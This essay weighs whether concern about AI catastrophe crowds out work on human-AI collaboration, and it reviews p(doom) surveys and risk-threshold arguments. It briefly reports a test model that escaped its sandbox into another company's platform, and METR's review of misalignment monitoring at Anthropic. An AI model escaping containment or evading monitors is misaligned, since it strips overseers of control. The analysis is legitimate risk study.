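# Does worry about AI catastrophe distract from the benefits of people and AI working together?

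## The claim, who makes it and what it assumes

Some writers hold that worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) draws public attention away from how people and AI can best work together, and that the attention would do more good there. The worry is that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Work on collaboration asks how a doctor, a teacher or a programmer might use AI to do better work, and what employers, schools and governments would have to change for that to happen.

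An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, including those that humanity would survive, such as an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions of people. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this habit on both sides of the debate. They take existential risk to mean mainly extinction, which is narrower than the definition given here. A person's p(doom) is their subjective estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people who quote the same figure may have different outcomes or dates in mind.

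The other side of the debate is about the benefits of people working with AI. If a radiologist finds more tumours in scans with AI than without it, the benefit is called augmentation. Synergy is a harder test, because the radiologist and the AI must find more together than either would alone. When the AI would find the most tumours by itself, the radiologist still gains from using it, but the patient would gain more from automation, in which the AI reads the scans without a radiologist.

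The last term comes from economics. The opportunity cost of spending time or money on something is the value of the best alternative given up. A foundation that spends $1 million on research into runaway AI cannot spend that money on training nurses to use diagnostic software. If the training was the best alternative, the opportunity cost of the research is whatever the training would have achieved.

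### Mollick's version and Messer's

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work, holds the moderate version of the claim. Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) ends with four possible futures: AI stops improving, improves slowly, keeps improving exponentially, or overtakes people altogether. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reported that Mollick thought both extremes unlikely and wanted readers to concentrate on the middle two. Wink (2024), in *Living and working with AI*, quotes the book's argument that focusing only on superintelligent machines, whether on their risks or their benefits, "robs us of our abilities to consider" the likelier worlds, in which AI is everywhere and people remain in control of it.

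In an essay for *Time* the same year, Mollick also argued that apocalyptic talk takes away people's agency. If the only question is whether to build a dangerous machine, a few dozen executives and senior officials will answer it, and everyone else can only wait. But managers and teachers already have decisions to make about AI. A company whose staff work faster can dismiss some of them, or it can keep them all and produce more. Mollick recommends keeping them, partly because workers who fear replacement hide their use of AI and so never teach colleagues what they have learned. Mollick wants people to worry about the "many small catastrophes" of bad decisions like these, repeated across thousands of workplaces and schools.

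*Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), an interview that Axios published on 2 November 2026, contains the most quoted version of the claim, which is that the focus on existential risk is "stealing all the attention". Mollick named several issues that he thinks are neglected as a result: the need for government policy on jobs that encourages augmentation rather than automation, the damage AI is doing to schools, the chance that it might become a universal tutor, and the ways it might improve health care that are less spectacular than curing cancer. He said that if panic about AI settles on extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

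In the same answer Mollick said, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse." People tend to leave that sentence out when they repeat the claim, which changes its meaning. Mollick's 2024 case rested partly on the danger being unlikely. His 2026 complaint is that catastrophe gets too much attention relative to the benefits, and someone who assigns a fairly high probability to catastrophe could agree with that.

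Dhaka's *Notebook for Co-Intelligence* quotes Mollick's claim, from page 189 of the book, that in field after field a person working with AI outperforms all but the best people working without it. This is a claim that AI augments people. It leaves open how the pair would compare with the AI alone, and that comparison is needed to tell whether the person still adds anything.

*Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* offers a good reply to the argument from agency, which is that discussing AI risk could just as well galvanise people. Mollick urges readers to take part in decisions about AI at work rather than leave them to others, and the larger danger involves much the same companies and complications. The reviewer compares the book to one on air pollution and wildfires that leaves out climate change because the subject is disempowering. The reply seems right but limited, since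 a head teacher can change how a school uses AI next term but has no comparable influence over the design of superintelligence.

*The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), a commentary published in Fortune on 16 October 2026, goes much further. Asked whether AI will end jobs or humanity, Stephen Messer answers no, "not unless we decide we want it", and expects the most magical period any generation has lived through. On Messer's account, the warnings came in two waves. From about 2013 to 2023, the prophets of doom forecast mass unemployment. The jobs stayed, with American unemployment between 4.3 and 4.5 percent through 2025 and most of 2026, so from late 2023 the same people warned of superintelligence and extinction instead. Messer explains this by saying that most of those who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous", because the danger makes them important.

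Messer also has an interest, having co-founded Collective[i], a company that sells AI software to corporate sales teams and presumably does better when the public fears AI less. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z backs AI companies, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on the firm's site. He called the development of AI a moral obligation and described public discussion of it as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia".

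Messer's evidence does not support the conclusion. Employment figures can refute a forecast about employment, but they have little bearing on whether a future system could escape human control, since such an event need not affect the unemployment rate beforehand. The chronology is also wrong. Ball, who is critical of the warnings, traces them back in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out near the start of Messer's first wave. A person can also reject doom without dismissing the engineering problem of making AI safe. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

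### The older complaint about present harms

Mollick and Messer both focus on benefits, but a better-known complaint is that talk of doom hides the harm AI is already doing. In June 2023, *Nature* urged readers in an editorial headline to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial objected to stories of an all-powerful machine because they feed a race between nations and encourage investment, which suits technology companies, and because they let a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

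Other versions from that spring and autumn were more measured. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, had just published a one-sentence statement, signed by many prominent people, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that people who misuse AI will do harm well before any AI acts alone. They wanted extreme risks to be discussed without dominating the conversation, which is close to what Mollick says now.

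The complaint came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, AI-generated child pornography, breach of copyright and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) as dangers that need urgent legislation, and cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's suggestion that existential claims may act as a smokescreen for them. Ball adds that a story about a rogue machine can draw attention away from a negligent company. When a model under test at OpenAI got out of its sealed environment and into another company's data platform, reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that OpenAI's engineers had switched off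 the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, sees a different harm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that a decade of doom talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could end the world conclude that it must be worth billions.

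Ball and Mollick both count jobs among the neglected problems, but their arguments otherwise support different remedies. Someone who accepts Ball's argument would want new laws against fraud and deepfakes, while accepting Mollick's would mean wanting better tutoring software and managers who redesign jobs instead of cutting them.

### Four premises

The argument for moving effort from catastrophe to collaboration depends on four premises.

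1. An AI catastrophe is improbable.
2. The gains from people and AI working together are large, and they need deliberate effort.
3. Attention to catastrophe reduces attention to those gains.
4. The next unit of effort does more good on collaboration than on catastrophe.

The third premise is a form of the distraction hypothesis, the general claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to other AI questions. The fourth is about marginal value, the good that the next dollar or researcher would do. This can be small even if the effort so far has done a lot of good on average.

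If catastrophe is not improbable, worry about it may still crowd out the benefits of people and AI working together, but that loss could be worth accepting. The case for moving effort from the risk to the benefits would then hold only if extra effort could do little to lower the risk. Much of the disagreement over distraction is probably about how likely catastrophe is, because people who think it likely rarely call worry about it a distraction.

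The premise about gains can fail in two ways. If the gains are small, worry about catastrophe has little to distract anyone from. If they are large but companies will pursue them for profit anyway, public attention and charitable money add little, and the argument fails even if optimistic forecasts about AI prove right. Mollick's answer to the second possibility is that unimaginative or stressed managers will use AI for layoffs and surveillance unless somebody pushes them towards something better. But Mollick also says that most chief executives do not want pure automation, because no company gains a lasting advantage by firing its staff. The more executives share that view, the less outside effort is needed to achieve the gains.

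The claim assumes that attention to catastrophe takes something away from the pursuit of AI's benefits. If it doesn't, it is not a distraction, and people who warn of catastrophe can't be blamed for causing one. One could still argue that collaboration deserves more effort than it gets. The two aims do compete within a fixed budget, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Whether they compete across a whole society is an open factual question, since society's total attention to AI can grow.

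The recommendation depends most on the last premise. Even if catastrophe is improbable, the gains are large and the two compete, the next researcher might do more good working on the risk if a few thousand people work on it while millions work on putting AI to use. Conversely, the next million dollars might be poorly spent on a fairly probable catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent.

Messer's argument doesn't need most of these premises. If there is no danger, effort spent on it is wasted and almost any other use of that effort is better. But the argument then depends entirely on the probability of catastrophe being zero or very close to it. Mollick accepts that there is a danger and relies on the third and fourth premises, but in the interview presents them as a worry, without evidence.

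*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of those two premises. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose. Public attention is also limited, and it tends to gather on one topic because people take cues from one another. They compare the risk from AI to that of a large asteroid strike, which could end humanity. Governments spend relatively little on preventing one because it is improbable and the money would come out of more pressing work, such as the move to clean energy. They add that legal limits on the open release of AI models, which make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, could hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies.

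The asteroid comparison supports less than it seems to. Astronomers can call a large strike improbable because people took the danger seriously enough to spend decades finding the objects and calculating their orbits. Richards and colleagues would not object, since they want some research on extinction to continue and deny only that it belongs among the world's top priorities. The neglected problems they list are harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and damage to workers. They do not argue that worry about extinction deprives people of AI's benefits, such as tutoring or medical diagnosis.

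### Why a low probability does not settle the matter

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial, and his reply also applies to Messer. The title summarizes a rule of risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule matters most for tail risks, which are unlikely but would do very great harm.

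Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court, by contrast, lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could lead to eight billion deaths, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

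Price offers two reference points for how low the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to be. The first is the Space Shuttle. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, and *Challenger* exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard. The second is commercial aviation, which is far safer. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. The limit is a comparison, not a derivation, and one could object to applying a rate per flight to a danger that humanity would face once. But one in ten million is so far below what people ordinarily mean by "unlikely" that the objection hardly matters.

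If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging. Richards and colleagues make a version of it, arguing that if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable in general but denies that it applies here, because the probabilities that AI researchers quote are far from tiny. The case for counting small probabilities also doesn't depend on an infinite loss, since eight billion lives is a finite number.

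Price's argument defeats the *Nature* editorial's dismissal. It also defeats Messer's, because employment data cannot lower the probability of extinction to anything like one in ten million. It has little force against Mollick or Richards and colleagues, who already agree that the danger merits study. A low bar for taking a risk seriously does not determine how much of the available money or attention the risk should get. Price's main example also makes false alarms seem nearly harmless. Postponing a shuttle launch until the weather warms up does little harm, but caution that delayed a medical use of AI could lead to deaths.

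Price also says that people should not judge a warning by the motives of the person who gives it, unless those motives affect whether the advice is credible. Both sides break this rule. The *Nature* editorial compared talk of existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand. Messer accuses those who warn of self-importance, and one could as easily accuse Messer of protecting sales. Such charges tend to cancel out, and none of them changes the probability of a catastrophe or the size of the gains from a good tutor. Critics of the warnings don't need to make such charges. Ball thinks that Coxon and others who spoke up in September 2026 were sincere, and Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but defends Coxon against attempts at character assassination. Motives deserve some weight when a speaker gives a number without reasoning, because the reader can then judge only the speaker's reliability, and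 the remedy is to ask for the reasoning.

### Testing the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers at European universities, have examined the distraction hypothesis most systematically. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They restate the popular complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects: AI attracts more hype and investment, technology executives dominate policy debates while pressing for self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

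Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they played risks down, so their influence probably comes from money and position. On corporate messaging, the paper cites Google, whose chief executive called biased output from its Gemini image generator unacceptable in February 2024 and took the feature offline. A company using distant risks to draw attention away from present ones would be unlikely to do that. On legislation, the paper also cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic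 risk.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that concern about extinction need not distract from present harms, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Judging by search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations, concern about present harms held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction.

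This is a persuasive answer to a loose argument, but its evidence is a handful of episodes from 2023 and 2024. Attention to present harms grew alongside talk of extinction, but it might have grown even more without that talk.

The larger limitation in judging Mollick's claim is that the test covers only harms. Extinction and deepfakes are both reasons to distrust and regulate AI companies, so alarm about one can increase alarm about the other. The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, does not believe that AI will exterminate anyone but thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Fear of AI gives people no similar reason to care about its benefits. A school that sees AI as a threat to the species might regulate it eagerly and be slow to try it as a tutor. The refutation therefore does not extend to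 benefits, and worry about catastrophe could even reduce interest in them.

Worry about catastrophe could also help people and AI work together. If Marcus is right that doom talk brings investors' billions into AI, part of that money pays for the tools that Mollick wants people to learn to use. The same effect would count as a harm in the complaint about companies' power, and the extra investment may go into automation instead.

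Testing the claim also requires specifying what attention to catastrophe is supposed to displace. The distraction could be in public concern, in money and talent, or in law, and each can change without the others. Public concern is the easiest to measure and the quickest to change. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and for planning children's birthday parties. Six months later, Coxon's resignation put extinction back on television. Grants and careers change more slowly, and a researcher with five years in AI safety will not retrain to design tutoring software because the news has changed.

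Law can also develop independently of public conversation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive observed in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that AI opportunity, not AI risk, was driving many political decisions. If Mollick's complaint were about governments, we would expect the opposite. Mollick's own words best fit a complaint about public conversation. Survey experiments at the University of Zurich test the claim in that sense, but their results can't show whether a foundation's grants for safety research are keeping anyone from getting a better tutor.

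## Judging how low the probability is

The argument for moving effort away from catastrophe rests on the premise that an AI catastrophe is improbable. Nobody can measure that probability, and most of the evidence consists of people's estimates. These range from well under 1 percent to 99.99 percent, the figure given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Some of the spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are answering different questions.

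### The current estimates

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most carefully worded recent figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, meaning that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The panel answered for two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

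In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk polled attendees, most of whom lead work in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave his own estimate in September 2026 while supporting Coxon's warning. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists his estimate alongside higher ones from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving states his directly in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind called a chance of at least 10 percent "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

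| Who answered | Outcome in question | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 people at the summit on existential risk | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
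| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

The summit's median of 25 percent covers anything that might end humanity or take away its control, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, because the question does not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but their answers don't show how much of the 25 percent they attributed to it. The institute's experts attribute about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Applying those shares to the summit's median would give between 8 and 17 percent. This is a rough illustration,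 because the two groups answered about different outcomes.

Each of the panel's figures assumes a particular scenario, and the institute published no overall figure, so readers have to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would get about 6 percent. The panel answered before OpenAI released a batch of new mathematical results in October 2026. Those results make the slow scenario harder to believe, although Klainerman cautions that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

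Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. The panel's median expert gives a probability of 5 percent for 2050, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger gives at least twice that probability for a worse outcome and a much earlier date, so the two estimates cannot both be right.

Dates also change as people repeat the figures. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's post accurately but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Hubinger's phrase was "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Coxon's warning did refer to the end of the decade, which may explain the error.

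Several other 2026 surveys are cited alongside these numbers but don't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that policy preference whether they put the probability at 1 percent or at 50. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, found that most of 111 national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat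 to human survival, but that doesn't show how likely they think it is.

A survey that seems to point the other way has the same limitation. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concludes that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might still name disinformation, because it is already happening.

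### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

Many of the percentages in older articles come from two exercises that predate most of today's AI systems. One was a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and of human extinction at 6 percent, while superforecasters put them at 9 percent and 1 percent.

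Those figures cover all causes, though people sometimes quote the 6 percent as if it were about AI alone. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The institute paid participants for persuasive arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

The survey is larger and less demanding. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions about the technology's future, as Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the exact wording and the spread of answers. Among the 1,321 researchers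 who answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers, and people quote both. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is better for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it weights the pessimists in proportion to their number. AI researchers have no agreed position, so neither figure can be called their shared view.

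AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that runs the survey, mentions a 2024 round, but Kauk was still using the 2023 figures in November 2026. Those figures may be out of date, because researchers have revised their forecasts quickly before. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their view of the danger may also have changed since 2023, in either direction.

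Kauk also put the same question to 241 AI language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers therefore add almost nothing to the human evidence, and a reader who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) will probably get something close to an average of the polls above.

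### Why the numbers differ

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. People who run organisations devoted to existential risk mostly took those jobs because they already thought the risk was high. This selection effect was milder among the experts in the 2022 tournament. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have found the subject most compelling. Employees of AI companies know the systems better than an outside panel can, but those who volunteer an estimate after a colleague resigns are not a random sample of employees. There is also pressure towards lower estimates, because most AI researchers would rather not believe that their life's work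 is dangerous.

Wording can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100 in two formats. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who mean "possible, but very unlikely" seem to give a small whole number when asked for a percentage and something like the odds of winning a lottery when asked for odds.

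An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts to be less suggestible because most already had settled views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3 percent to 0.004 percent, so it would be good to run the test on them too.

The 2023 survey also contains answers that are hard to reconcile. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. A separate group of respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. That is double the figure for AI advances in general, though loss of control is only one way those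 advances could end badly.

Estimates also depend on what counts as doom. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here, even if nobody died. The institute's panel counts only deaths, so its estimates of 2 or 10 percent exclude a peaceful and permanent loss of control but include a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild. One respondent at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

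If the threshold for catastrophe is low enough, the same panel's median expert thinks one is more likely than not, giving a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Scribner reproduces estimates from MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent by 2030. The institute's experts give at most 1 percent for the same date, so the two groups must be using "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes.

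The time horizon may explain more of the dispute than either side realises. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger spent weeks trying to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. The sceptics mostly expected slower change and more time to respond to it. That difference matters when choosing where to put effort this decade, because a danger that arrives in 2300 leaves plenty of time to do other things first, such as training nurses.

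I would not rely on any single estimate of existential risk from AI by 2100. A decision should make sense at any probability from about 0.1 percent to somewhat over 10 percent.

### Whether guesses should guide policy

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters estimate tomorrow's chance of rain from physics and long records, and a century of flights provides data for estimating the chance of dying in a plane crash. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count. On this view, averaging many people's estimates doesn't help, because none of them has any basis.

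The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a number by the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an orbit. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for AI extinction, which leaves personal judgement. They accept that some people have good judgement about elections or wars, but see no reason to think it extends to AI extinction. Forecasters build their track records on questions that resolve quickly and often. Those records can't show whether someone who says 1 percent should have said 0.01 percent, because that would take thousands of similar cases.

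People who give such numbers often concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and told CNN that anyone who estimates probabilities like that is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. Forecasters have also missed on nearer questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and experts about 9 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, since they were further off than the experts about the speed of progress, but a better forecast about a mathematics contest doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

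The usual reply is that acting as if the probability were zero also relies on an estimate, and one with no better support. A government that declines to prepare because the forecasts are unreliable behaves as it would if it knew there was no danger. Missing data widens the range of reasonable estimates in both directions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who think the warnings are probably unfounded should take them seriously. It borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison to a driver who heads for a cliff hoping to run out of petrol first.

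I think the reply succeeds against anyone who argues that we should ignore the risk because nobody knows how likely it is, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue this. They want governments to choose policies that are worth having however large the risk is, even if it is negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Their advice does not help with policies that are worthwhile only if the danger is substantial. A halt to the training of more capable models would give up too much if the risk is one in a million but might be worthwhile if it is one in ten, so deciding on one requires some view about which figure is closer to the truth.

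A practical way to use such poor estimates is to work through the decision with several of them. If a foundation would fund the same safety project whether the probability of catastrophe was 0.1 percent or 10 percent, it doesn't need to settle on a number. If its decision changes somewhere in between, it has at least learned that the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below that point. It should avoid the false precision of basing a budget on one median from whichever survey is at hand.

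### What tests of today's systems add

Evaluators can examine whether existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe now and, if not, what prevents them. This evidence does not depend on anyone's forecast for 2100.

On 20 October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the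 public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is still a judgement, and METR describes it as one. Unlike a p(doom), it is based on particular systems, tests and documents that the reviewers examined, and they gave reasons that others can check. Anyone relying on a low probability needs to know those reasons. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it could rise as capabilities improve, and AI companies are spending money to improve them.

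Other statements fit this reading. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger said "the risk from present models is low". That is compatible with a risk of over 10 percent within a decade if the models change enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow down.

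The risk may not rise, since safeguards might improve along with capabilities, and a more capable model could turn out easier to instruct. But anyone who considers catastrophe improbable because nothing terrible has happened so far is relying on the limits of existing models, and capability is the factor changing fastest. That judgment needs checking again with each generation of models, perhaps every few months at the present rate. A decision that takes years to reverse, such as closing a research programme, should allow for the possibility that the judgment will change.

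### When to ignore a small probability

If the probability is small, the standard way to weigh it against the harm is to multiply the two, which gives the expected loss. A 1 percent chance that eight billion people die has an expected loss of 80 million lives. This is an average over many imaginary repetitions, but in the one real case, the number of deaths would be zero or eight billion.

The rule leads to absurd results if it is followed without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is better known for warning about AI, described the problem in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*, in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks this is. Pascal says one in a quadrillion, so the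 mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying the reward by its probability gives about a thousand happy days, which is worth far more than the contents of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised a larger reward to make up for it.

The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), would stop the mugger by treating probabilities below a threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon proposed the same idea in the eighteenth century. He set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man gives that risk no thought. Monton allows people to have different thresholds and favours a far lower one, around one in a quadrillion.

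Any threshold is hard to apply because the result depends on how risks are grouped. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe might consist of a thousand different ways for things to go wrong, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Each would be ignored because it falls below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, even though their combined probability is a hundred times that threshold. A defender of thresholds has to say which grouping is right, and can't work that out from the threshold itself.

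Hayden Wilkinson defends counting even the tiniest probabilities in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His argument starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99 percent chance of saving many more lives seems better. Reducing that probability by a hundredth of itself, and again making the number of lives much larger, seems better still. After about 2,060 such steps, the probability is down to one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from step to step, then a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some enormous number of people is better than saving one person for certain.

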